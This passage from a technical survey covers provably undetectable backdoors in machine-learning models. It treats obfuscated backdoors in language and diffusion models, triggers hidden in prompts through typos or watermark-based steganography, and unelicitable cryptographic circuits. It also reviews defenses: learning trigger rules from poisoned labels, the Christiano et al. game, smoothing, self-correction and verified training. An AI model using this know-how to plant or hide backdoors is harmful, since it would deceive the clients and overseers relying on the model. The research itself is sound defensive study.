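The proof compares two versions of one trained model, so it also works for a fixed pretrained network. Even a tester who had the original network could not tell whether the obfuscated version contained a backdoor, although a client who had the original could use it instead.

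### A second model inside a language model

Kalavasis and colleagues define a language model as a function that takes a window of $k$ tokens (words or word fragments) and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Tokens come from a finite list, so converting the model into a circuit requires no rounding of the input.

The attacker also needs a way to hide bits in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a pair of functions, called Embed and Extract here. Embed takes a prompt $t$ and a secret string $m$ and returns an altered prompt, and Extract recovers the string:

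$$\text{Extract}(\text{Embed}(t,m))=m.$$

A delivered model $\tilde f$ is backdoored if there is a condition $E$ on the extracted string such that

$$\tilde f(t)\approx\begin{cases}\hat f(t)&\text{if }E(\text{Extract}(t))=1,\\ f(t)&\text{if }E(\text{Extract}(t))=0.\end{cases}$$

In their construction, $E$ checks whether the generator maps the extracted string to the stored value $y$. The key holder activates the backdoor by embedding $s^*$ in a prompt. The rest of the construction is the same as for classifiers, and the same proof shows that the obfuscated model is white-box undetectable. An ordinary prompt will practically never activate the backdoor, because finding a prompt that activates it without the key would require breaking the generator.

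The theorem guarantees the second model's behaviour only on the activated prompt. A language model generates each token from the prompt and the tokens it has generated so far, so its input has changed by the second token, and the definition does not ensure that Extract still finds the seed in the longer text. An attacker could fix this by making Extract read only the user's part of the conversation, as long as that part stays within the context window.

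The language-model version also leaves out the signature check, so the backdoor is replicable. Every activated prompt carries the same seed, so someone who obtains one such prompt and knows how Extract works can embed the seed in other prompts. A signature is hard to add because it has to cover the prompt, and embedding it changes the prompt. Numerical inputs avoid this problem because the content and the signature are in separate bits. Kalavasis and colleagues add that it is not obvious how to define non-replicability for text, and leave this for future work. For example, if an onlooker changes one comma in an activated prompt and it still works, the definition has to specify whether the result counts as a new activated prompt.

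### Hiding the trigger in ordinary text

Kalavasis and colleagues illustrate steganography, the hiding of one message inside another, with a dictionary that lists a common typo for each word. The correct spelling stands for 0 and the typo for 1. They do not build a method of steganography.

The trigger in this example would be easy to notice in practice, because a 128-bit seed needs 128 words from the dictionary, and on average 64 of them would be misspelt. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that a client could defeat the scheme by first having another language model correct the typos in each prompt, but they expect that attackers could find triggers that survive such measures.

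Their formal definition requires only that Extract recover the string from the altered prompt. The altered prompt doesn't have to look natural or keep its meaning, so a function that overwrote the end of the prompt with 128 zeros and ones would also qualify. The theorem therefore proves that the backdoor is hidden in the model, but someone reading the prompt might still notice the trigger.

### What the client would have to accept

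The definition of iO applies only to circuits of equal size, and the backdoored circuit is larger than the honest one. The proof therefore works only if an honest supplier pads its circuit to the same size before obfuscating it, a step that Kalavasis and colleagues do not list. If a classifier's backdoor always returns the same output when activated, the padding has to cover little more than the check that activates it, but for a language model it may have to cover an entire second model. An attacker could avoid most of this padding by running the honest model with a hidden instruction in front of the prompt, which adds few gates.

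The client also has to accept obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reasons for it, such as protecting their intellectual property and training data. They suggest that a company could even publish an obfuscated model, which would save the cost of answering users' queries without revealing more than the answers would. This argument relies on virtual black-box obfuscation, a stronger guarantee than iO gives. They also see it as an advantage that nobody could reuse parts of an obfuscated network for other tasks. But many clients want to adapt a language model to their own data, and would have reason to refuse a model that prevents this.

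No supplier could deliver such a model today. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls iO impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as "a heavy cryptographic hammer". Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand gates, so a model with a billion weights needs about a trillion gates for each token in its window, before the obfuscator makes the circuit larger. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They ask whether practical but unproven obfuscation methods could replace iO, and whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough for a proof.

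### Visible backdoors that nobody else can activate

Without obfuscation, the circuit $\tilde C$ would be visibly backdoored but still unelicitable, like the loan classifier with a signature checker. Anyone could read the stored string $y$, but no efficient algorithm could find a seed that $G$ maps to it.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) describes a backdoor that Draguns et al. built for transformer language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). No polynomial-time adversary can elicit the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Draguns et al. compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights as transformer modules, instead of training the model to imitate them. Eggen et al. add that the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

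A white-box undetectable backdoor must also be unelicitable if activated replies are easy to recognise and honest models never produce them. If someone could efficiently find activating prompts for such a backdoored model, they could run the same search on any suspicious model and check the reply, which would be an efficient test for the backdoor. The converse is false, since the unobfuscated $\tilde C$ is unelicitable but white-box detectable.

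The difference matters to a client who has the weights. An engineer who finds the comparison with $y$ in the unobfuscated $\tilde C$ can overwrite its result with "accept" and observe what $\hat C$ does, without learning the seed. An attacker might prevent this by encrypting $\hat C$ so that only someone with the seed can decrypt it, but the engineer would still know that something was hidden there.

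### Undetectable watermarks for text and images

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets someone with a secret key recognise the output. In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir constructed watermarks for language models that nobody can efficiently detect without the key. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that undetectable backdoors are defined by the same computational indistinguishability, applied to models instead of outputs.

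*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) gives a later watermarking method that works for many kinds of generative model. A generator takes a prompt and random bits, which decide between the possible continuations. For example, if two words are equally likely, one random bit can choose between them. The method replaces these random bits with a codeword from a pseudorandom code. Without the key, codewords look like random bits, but the key holder can recognise one even after part of it has changed.

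*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes how one such code generates its key, a secret list of parity checks. Each check covers $t$ positions in the codeword, and before any errors, the bits at those positions contain an even number of ones. A codeword of 10,000 bits has 9,900 checks.

Suppose each check covers three positions and errors have changed 10% of the bits. A check still holds if an even number of its three bits changed, which happens with probability $(1+0.8^3)/2$, or about 76%. The key holder would count roughly 7,480 successful checks. A random string would satisfy about 4,950, give or take 50, so the key holder can easily tell the two apart.

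Checking only three positions at a time would be insecure. A codeword with ten thousand positions has only about $1.7\times10^{11}$ groups of three, and someone with a few hundred codewords could test all of them. The number of positions per check therefore has to grow with the length of the codeword. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), pseudorandom codes can be built if learning parity with noise is sufficiently hard. In this problem, a solver has to distinguish many sums of secret bits modulo 2, some of them wrong, from random bits. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) notes that later work weakened the original assumptions for codes with a secret key.

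A short proof shows that if codewords are pseudorandom, no efficient tester can detect the watermark, whatever prompts it chooses. Suppose a tester could distinguish watermarked replies from ordinary ones. Then one could distinguish codewords from random strings by using the strings as the generator's random bits and giving the replies to the tester, which contradicts the assumption that codewords are pseudorandom.

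*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) applied the method to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. It used the pseudorandom code to select the initial noise. Each number in Gaussian noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a codeword can determine the signs while the sizes stay random. In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the watermark could carry 512 bits and survive attempts to remove it, or carry up to 2,500 bits when there were no such attempts.

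These watermarks are not backdoors in the weights, because the operator changes only the random bits used for sampling. Someone who downloads the weights and draws their own random bits gets output without a watermark. The key only lets its holder recognise the model's output, not change the model's behaviour on a chosen input. The proofs cover testers who see only outputs, but anyone who could read the operator's sampling code would find the key there.

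Watermarks could, however, provide the steganography that the language-model backdoor needs. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) points out that undetectability in watermarking is the same property as secrecy in steganography, and that an undetectable watermark carrying several bits gives robust steganography. An attacker could have a language model write a prompt with the seed $s^*$ hidden in its word choices. The prompt would contain no suspicious typos. Light editing might not remove the trigger, because some pseudorandom codes tolerate a constant fraction of substitutions and random deletions. But this method writes a new prompt instead of altering an existing one, the prompt has to be long enough to carry the seed, and the backdoored model must contain the decoder.

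### Diffusion models and newer proofs

Kalavasis and colleagues do not discuss image generators, but their circuit theorem allows outputs of any length. A diffusion model is an ordinary function from a prompt to an image once its initial noise and any later random numbers are fixed, so a supplier could convert it into a circuit that takes those random values as additional input. The same proof would then show that the supplier could hide a second image generator inside an obfuscated one. The trigger could be in the written prompt, which would avoid the problem of a changing input because the prompt stays the same throughout the denoising steps. The proof would still require honest suppliers to obfuscate their models too, and obfuscation would still take an enormous amount of computation.

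Two limited searches of the preprint literature found no newer proof of white-box undetectability for autoregressive or diffusion models, but they could have missed one.

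## Proofs of what a defender can do

A client who cannot detect whether a model contains a backdoor can still try to defend against one. They could work out which inputs activate it, refuse suspicious inputs one at a time, neutralise the mechanism without looking for it, or supervise the training so that nobody can plant it. Researchers have proved that each of these defences can work under certain assumptions, most of which concern how the backdoor got into the model or how simple the correct answers are.

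### Recovering a rule that came from labels

An attacker who can only poison labels has to teach the model a rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that a defender can learn that rule too.

Let $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ otherwise. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution $\mathcal D$, labels each one with $V(x)$, and runs a training procedure, Train, on the labelled sample $S$. For a language model, labelling an input 1 means pairing it with a reply the attacker chose. $V$ may affect training only through these labels, so the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on it. A simple test $B$ checks whether the backdoor fires on an input, for example by comparing the model's reply with the attacker's. Suppose the trained model misses at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction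 $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs.

The lemma is about the function $h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$, which trains the model and reports whether the backdoor fires. This function is an approximate copy of the rule:

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\;\le\;\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

Train and $B$ both run efficiently, and the rule influences them only through $S$, so computing $h_S$ from $S$ is an ordinary learning algorithm. $h_S$ errs on exactly the inputs where the installed backdoor misfires, which gives the bound.

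If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run Train and obtain an equally good copy. Otherwise, no efficient poisoning attack can install the rule, because a successful attack would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning it. Making the rule depend on a secret key does not help the attacker, because a defender with full access can read a key that arrives with the input, and any other key can affect the weights only through the labels.

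The bound separates errors on triggers from errors on other inputs because overall accuracy can be misleading when triggers are rare. If one input in a thousand is a trigger, a rule that never fires is right 99.9% of the time but useless to the defender, because it misses every trigger. The defender's copy has the same error rate on triggers as the attacker's backdoor.

A defender who recovers a backdoor's rule can recognise triggers and block them, but won't necessarily be able to produce new ones, just as anyone with a public key can check a signature without being able to forge one.

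### The experiment on four language models

Kaneko fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B to answer every trigger with one fixed sentence. In the main experiment, each input was a list of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1023, written as text. An input is a trigger if multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the products and dividing the sum by 1024 leaves a remainder of at least 512.

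In the easy version, one secret weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule depends only on whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all sixteen weights are random. Recovering them is a case of Learning With Rounding, which is related to the lattice problem behind the random-feature backdoor. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled inputs, but trained it to answer "yes" or "no" instead of giving the attacker's sentence.

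Kaneko also ran the test on three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern of word choice (BITE). The table gives the results with 10,000 training triggers. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
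|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen random weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word choice | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages. With ten triggers, both sides did no better than chance even on the easy rule. Their accuracies rose together as the number of triggers increased. On the hard rule, the attacked models memorised their training examples without learning the rule. They classified 82% to 87% of those examples correctly but did no better than chance on new inputs.

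The defender in the proof copies the attacker's procedure exactly, so that case needs no experiment. The experimental results show that a differently trained learner also matches the attacker. They are weaker evidence about cryptography, because the experiment uses sixteen coordinates and lattice schemes normally use hundreds. At sixteen, Kaneko relies on such rules being difficult for gradient-based training, not on their being hard to learn in general. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning cannot install this rule, but a specialised algorithm might still learn it.

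### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. It does not help a client tell whether a model has a backdoor, find a first trigger, or remove the behaviour.

In a second experiment, Kaneko measured how hard the triggers are to find. The backdoor fired only if all of $k$ particular strings appeared in the text, with $k$ between 1 and 10. A defender with correct labels needed about as many examples as the attacker to reach 95% accuracy. Kaneko then replaced these labels with ones obtained through Piccolo, which searches for strings that make a model give a certain reply. The defender ran the backdoored model on texts built from the strings it found and noted when the backdoor fired. These labels worked as well as the correct ones for $k\le2$ but took roughly three times as many examples for $k$ from 3 to 8. At $k=9$ some of the five runs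 failed even with 10,000 examples, and at $k=10$ most did. The search also targeted the attacker's fixed sentence, which a real defender might not know.

An attacker can avoid the theorem by installing the backdoor through something other than labels. But the theorem still covers poisoned preference data if the poisoned comparisons can be computed efficiently from labelled examples of the rule. The same reasoning does not extend to the tampered random numbers in the random-feature backdoor. If an attacker could compute those numbers efficiently from labelled examples of a hard rule, the whole procedure would be an efficient way to learn that rule.

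The theorem does not cover self-supervised encoders because they train without labels. For text, the test $B$ is easy to write when the activated reply is a fixed sentence, but hard when the backdoor makes a model recommend one bank slightly more often, because that does not show in a single reply. A reinforcement-learning agent that trains in an environment violates the condition that observations are independent draws from a fixed $\mathcal D$, because its observations depend on its earlier actions.

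### Judging one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker much more freedom and lets it write the backdoored function directly. In return, the defender has the easier task of judging whether one particular input activates the backdoor. The paper defines a game with four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an honest function $f$ from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
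2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from $\mathcal D$.

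The attacker must choose $f$ before learning $x^*$. Otherwise, they could choose an $f$ that fires only on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that fires only on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that fires on one random point, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess.

With the order as given, the defender can learn a substitute for the function they received. They draw about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, label them with the received function, learn a new function from these examples, and check whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. A sample this small misses the tampered inputs with probability at least 4/5, but it can still be large enough to learn $f$ well. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

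The success of this strategy depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The proof implies that the defender loses with probability at most about $15\,d\,\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker may change one input in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs and the defender loses at most 1.5% of the time. Christiano and colleagues prove that no strategy does better by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited computing power.

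The learning method in this general proof takes exponential time. But many classes have an efficient learner, which reaches any desired accuracy from random labelled examples in polynomial time. The defender can use that learner instead, so any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently.

### Defence without learning

Defence can also be easier than learning, as with decision trees that ask yes-or-no questions about the bits of a random input. A leaf at depth $k$ receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. Suppose $x^*$ reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the honest tree and at depth $b$ in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. If the attacker may change the output on only a fraction $2^{-60}$ of inputs and $a$ is at most 30, then $b$ must be at least 30. An honest tree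 with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one random input in a million that deep, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever an input reaches depth 30. This requires no training data and takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because the defender examines how the function reaches its answer. They warn that simple versions can fail. Thomas Read found a pair of Boolean formulas that disagree on a single input. In the backdoored one, each gate receives each combination of values with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs, so checking for rare activity at the gates would not detect the backdoor.

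### Why general circuits defeat the defender

Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense strategy works for all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The attacker's honest circuit computes a pseudorandom function. It contains a secret key $K$ and assigns every input a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. After learning $x^*$, the attacker "punctures" $K$. The punctured key gives the same bits for all other inputs but reveals nothing about the bit for $x^*$. The backdoored circuit contains the punctured key and, stored separately, the wrong bit for $x^*$. The attacker obfuscates both circuits.

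The proof compares the honest and backdoored circuits through a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the correct bit for $x^*$. The third circuit computes the same function as the honest one, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored bit, and someone with only the punctured key cannot tell whether that bit is correct. An efficient defender can therefore do no better than random guessing, even though the attacker changed the circuit's output on only one input.

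The honest circuit in this proof returns random-looking bits that nobody could learn to predict. The theorem rules out a defence that works for every circuit, but a classifier that has learned something useful may belong to a smaller class that can be defended. Knowing how the circuit was built can also help, since a defender with the original key $K$ would find $x^*$ immediately. Kaneko points out that a poisoning attacker never chooses the function directly, so this obstacle does not arise in the label channel.

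The game also leaves out some of the best-known backdoors, because its trigger is an ordinary draw from $\mathcal D$, such as a particular loan applicant whom the supplier wants to favour. An application activated with a digital signature is not an ordinary draw, so a learner that is accurate on ordinary applications is not guaranteed to be accurate on it.

Large networks can compute any Boolean circuit of moderate size, so the class of all such networks is too rich for a general defence, and nobody has proved that real language models belong to a useful smaller class. Christiano and colleagues suggest a version of the game for numerical outputs, but it does not fit the near-collision backdoor for embeddings, because each of the two colliding inputs gets a normal embedding and neither would look wrong on its own. In reinforcement learning, changing one of a policy's actions changes which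 observations come next. The honest and backdoored policies then no longer receive inputs from the same distribution $\mathcal D$, and a change that affects few inputs can alter a whole episode.

### Smoothing over nearby inputs

A client can also try to disable a backdoor without identifying the tampered model or the activated inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse randomised smoothing, a defence originally developed against adversarial examples. The client makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and combines the classifier's answers. The noise would destroy a signature in the input's low-order digits, because a single wrong bit makes the signature invalid.

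The client has to know roughly how much activating the backdoor changes an input, because the noise must be slightly larger than that change. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes or changes of a different type. In the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would also ruin the classifier's answers on ordinary inputs. The random-feature backdoor seems to be such a case, because noise on the scale of its key would be much larger than the small distances the classifier relies on.

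In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe another weakness of smoothing. It assumes that the model is right on most points near the input, but a malicious supplier can make the model wrong on all of them. In their example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector from a company with a secret list of favoured taxpayers. The company can make the detector approve every filing that resembles a favoured person's, so smoothing would average many wrong answers. Such filings are too rare to affect the detector's measured accuracy.

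The near-collision backdoor for deep networks survives smoothing for a different reason. Its first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$, and the key $z$ makes $Az$ almost zero. For any noise vector $\eta$,

$$A(x+z+\eta)=A(x+\eta)+Az\approx A(x+\eta),$$

so $x$ and $x+z$ still collide after the client adds the same noise to both, and their averaged embeddings are nearly equal too.

Smoothing needs a notion of distance between inputs, which text lacks. A client could correct typos or paraphrase the prompt, but nobody can bound how far a trigger might spread through the prompt's wording. It is also unclear how to average several different replies.

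### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (STOC 2025) avoid the problem of corrupted neighbourhoods by querying the model far from the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to find them.

The method comes from work on correcting faulty programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results. Each trial takes three calls, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. After enough trials with different values of $u$, the majority answer is almost certainly right, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

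The security definition requires the defender's output to have nearly the same distribution for every sufficiently accurate model the supplier might deliver. The supplier's choice among accurate models then has almost no effect on the output, so it cannot introduce a backdoor there. The defender can check accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples and only needs to query the model. The guarantee therefore also covers white-box undetectable backdoors, and it holds for inputs the attacker chose. The defender has to assume that the true answers follow a simple pattern, which the attacker cannot influence.

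#### Linear and polynomial answers

Suppose first that the correct answer is close to a linear function of $n$ numerical inputs. To estimate the answer at $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two predictions to $x^*$. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median of the estimates.

Each of the two points, taken by itself, has to look like a uniformly random input, because the model is likely to be right only on such inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore weight the choice of the second point away from $x^*$, since picking it evenly along the line would land near $x^*$ too often. If $x^*$ is the centre of a ten-dimensional ball, an even choice would put the point in the inner half of the radius 50% of the time, but that region contains only 1/1,024 of the ball's volume.

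This weighting makes the result less precise. In high dimensions, the two points usually lie close together and far from $x^*$, so extending the line multiplies small errors by a factor of about $n$. The theorem therefore requires both the model and the best linear formula to be about $20n$ times as precise as the final answer. To guarantee a house price to within \$1,000 from 100 inputs, both would have to match the true price to within 50 cents for most houses. However, the defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with $n$. Learning the linear function from scratch would take at least on the order of $n$ examples.

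An attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the permitted error. If the deviations from the linear formula are random, a refined version of the defense stops the attacker from shifting the average answer and amplifies errors less.

For polynomials of degree $D$, the defender queries $D+1$ points on a line and fits a polynomial through them. The required precision grows roughly like $(nD^2)^D$.

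#### Answers that depend on a few parities

The second group of results covers functions that give a yes-or-no answer to an input of $n$ bits, each written as $+1$ or $-1$. One can write any such function as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the bits. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the true function is close to one whose nonzero weights all have absolute value at least $\tau$.

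Tampering with a small part of a function cannot change any of these weights by much. If the model and the ideal function each have a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$, their weights differ by at most $\tau/3$. A parity with true weight $\tau$ or more therefore still has a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ in the model, and one with true weight zero has at most $\tau/3$. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm uses queries to find all parities with large weights, so the attacker can neither hide a real parity nor add a false one. The defender keeps the list of parities, discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from trusted labelled data, which produces a complete clean model.

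Small decision trees have this structure. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of $n$, the defence runs in polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone. But the delivered classifier must be extremely accurate. The bound permits errors on about 0.17% of inputs for a tree of depth 2, and on fewer than three in a hundred million for a tree of depth 10 with 1,024 input bits.

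#### Where the structure is missing

Removing a backdoor can take as much work as retraining if the true answers have no pattern, because the model's answers on some inputs then can't be used to infer the correct answers on others. All the constructions also require uniformly distributed inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that this matters because queries to a model give no general advantage over random examples when the input distribution can be anything. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

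Ordinary text and photographs are not uniformly distributed, and nobody has found a simple formula of these types for the right reply to a prompt. Many replies can be equally good, so the defender would also have to decide which distribution of replies to restore. An input has no single correct embedding, because rotating all of an encoder's vectors changes the numbers but leaves the encoder equally useful. A reinforcement-learning problem can have well-defined best actions, but the defender would need a simple rule for them and a known distribution of observations that does not depend on the policy.

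### Verifying the training run

A client can demand proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed, instead of repairing the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues point to cryptographic protocols that let a supplier convince a client that it ran a long computation correctly, without the client repeating it. A supplier who had added a signature checker or edited the weights could not produce such a proof, because the agreed algorithm includes neither step.

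The random-feature backdoor would pass because it tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof must also cover where they came from. The client can provide the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest.

Two parties can also generate random numbers jointly, using a protocol called coin flipping. The supplier chooses a random string and sends the client a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope. The client then announces a string of its own, the supplier reveals the committed string, and they add the two strings bit by bit. Each party had to fix its string before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. Certified randomness would also stop the near-collision backdoor, because that attack too depends on choosing the first layer.

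Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the client's limited knowledge a more serious problem. Verification works if the supplier only provides computing power, but many clients also pay for expertise and could not specify the training algorithm. Verification also does not show that the data are clean, since a model trained exactly as agreed on poisoned data would still pass.

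The data are the main difficulty for encoders and generative models. Their developers usually collect the training material themselves, so a client would have to approve a vast collection before the proof gave much assurance. A reinforcement-learning agent's data do not exist until training begins. If a simulator ran on certified random numbers, the proof could cover the environment and the agent's exploration. No proof of this kind can cover a physical robot's surroundings or the judgements of human raters, so the client would have to trust whoever recorded them.

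### When every defender can be fooled

A defender who trains the model honestly can still face malicious inputs. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2026), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss ask when a single attack works against every defender. A transferable attack produces a batch of inputs that makes every defender below a certain size commit many errors, and that these defenders cannot tell from a natural batch. An adversarial defence is an accurate model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs that together withstand every attacker below a certain size.

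Every learnable classification task provably has either a successful attack or a successful defence if the stronger side has roughly the square of the weaker side's computing resources. For example, a party with $10^{12}$ units of computation has either an attack that works against all defenders with well under $10^6$ units or a defence that holds against all attackers of that size. The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game.

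The guarantees are numerically weak. With one set of parameters, the attack causes errors on 10% of a batch. The defence limits errors to 25% unless the rule flags the attacker's inputs and natural inputs at rates that differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags about half of all inputs, detecting a difference that small would take on the order of a hundred million inputs.

This either-or result fails for some generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. A defender can still succeed on this task by doing extra computation after seeing the attacker's inputs. The task is artificial, built from encryption and proof systems, so the result does not show how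 ordinary text generation behaves.

These results do not protect a bank that buys its classifier from a dishonest supplier. The defence is guaranteed only if the defender follows the prescribed training procedure, but here the supplier does the training. If a defence exists, a bank with enough resources could train a robust model itself, but that does not help it check a model it has received. If the task has a transferable attack, removing every backdoor would still leave the bank's model open to manipulation.

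An earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), is more closely connected to backdoors. It proved that every classification task has a defence, a transferable attack or a watermark. The watermark is a kind of backdoor in which the trainer publishes an accurate model and keeps a set of natural-looking inputs on which nobody with limited resources can avoid errors, even with access to the model. According to Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss, any such watermark can be turned into a transferable attack on the same defenders. This is plausible because someone who fails with the model's help would also fail without it.

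A backdoor that a weaker party can neither recognise in use nor correct is therefore possible only in classification tasks where that party was already vulnerable to an attack without a backdoor. Most backdoors do not meet this standard. For example, the bank could defeat a signature-based backdoor by training its own small classifier that ignores the low-order digits.

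## Experiments with image classifiers and self-supervised encoders

The white-box proofs for random-feature classifiers and embedding networks rely on hiding the key in random weights that training never changes, but ordinary image classifiers train all their layers. In May 2026, two groups of researchers tried to backdoor such networks by planting a spike, which is extra variance in the weights along one secret direction, as in the ReLU backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. The backdoors worked, and the detectors the groups tried mostly missed them. However, one group only conjectures that its backdoor is undetectable, and the other group's proof does not cover the models it tested.

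### Trained weights follow no known formula

Training makes a network's weights depend on the data and on one another, unlike the independent Gaussian numbers in a random-feature classifier. Eggen and colleagues cite Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who found that weight matrices become strongly non-random during training, with structure that reflects the data. Nobody has described the resulting distribution mathematically, which Eggen and colleagues call an open problem.

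Some tests for planted spikes are also less reliable on trained layers. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, the columns vary more along some directions than others by chance, but random-matrix theory predicts that the variance along any direction will hardly exceed $4\sigma^2$. A direction with clearly larger variance would be good evidence of a planted spike in an untrained layer, but in a trained layer it may just be a feature that the network has learned.

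Still, the missing formula for the honest weights hinders proofs more than tests, because a tester can run the honest training algorithm, say, a hundred times and compare the resulting networks with a suspicious one. A proof has to show that no efficient comparison would detect the backdoor, which seems hard to do without some mathematical description of the honest weights.

### A proof that starts from noisy weights

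*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, gets around this problem by adding noise. The attacker starts with an honestly trained classifier that consists of a large encoder and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the encoder's output into class scores. The attack changes only the fully connected layers. If $w$ is the list of original weights leading into one unit of such a layer, the proof compares two altered versions:

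$$\text{reference: } w+\eta,\qquad\qquad \text{backdoored: } w+\eta+\xi s.$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate, $s$ is a secret direction of length 1, and $\xi$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$, drawn separately for each unit. The trigger is a faint pattern, the same for every image, that changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. It shifts the encoder's output along $s$. The altered units respond to this shift, and the last layer turns their response into a high score for the class the attacker chose.

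After subtracting $w$, a tester has either pure Gaussian noise or noise with extra variance along $s$. Telling these apart is sparse PCA, the problem behind the ReLU backdoor. To solve a sparse PCA problem, one could scale the given samples, add them to $w$, and give the resulting classifier to the tester. An efficient tester with a constant advantage would therefore solve a problem believed to be hard. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that smaller advantages remain possible, so the guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one, as it is for the ReLU backdoor.

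The theorem compares the backdoored classifier with a noisy copy of the original rather than with the original. Choudhary and colleagues justify this by arguing that a little noise does not change what the classifier does. In their tests, the noisy copies gave the same answer as the originals on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images. If so, a noisy copy is as free of backdoors as the original, and a detector that flags it raises a false alarm. Since no efficient detector can separate the backdoored model from noisy copies, any efficient detector that catches the backdoor must also flag many harmless models.

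Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. This objection is sound if the client asked for ordinary training, because the client can then reject any model that shows signs of added noise without determining whether it has a backdoor. Obfuscated networks have the same weakness, but clients would accept noise much more easily than obfuscation. The noise changed accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so a supplier could plausibly make adding it routine.

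Eggen and colleagues also object that the construction relies on ReLU units, which many newer networks have replaced. This reliance matters only if the signal has to pass through several fully connected layers, and the ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer models in the experiments have only one such layer.

### Results for nine combinations of network and dataset

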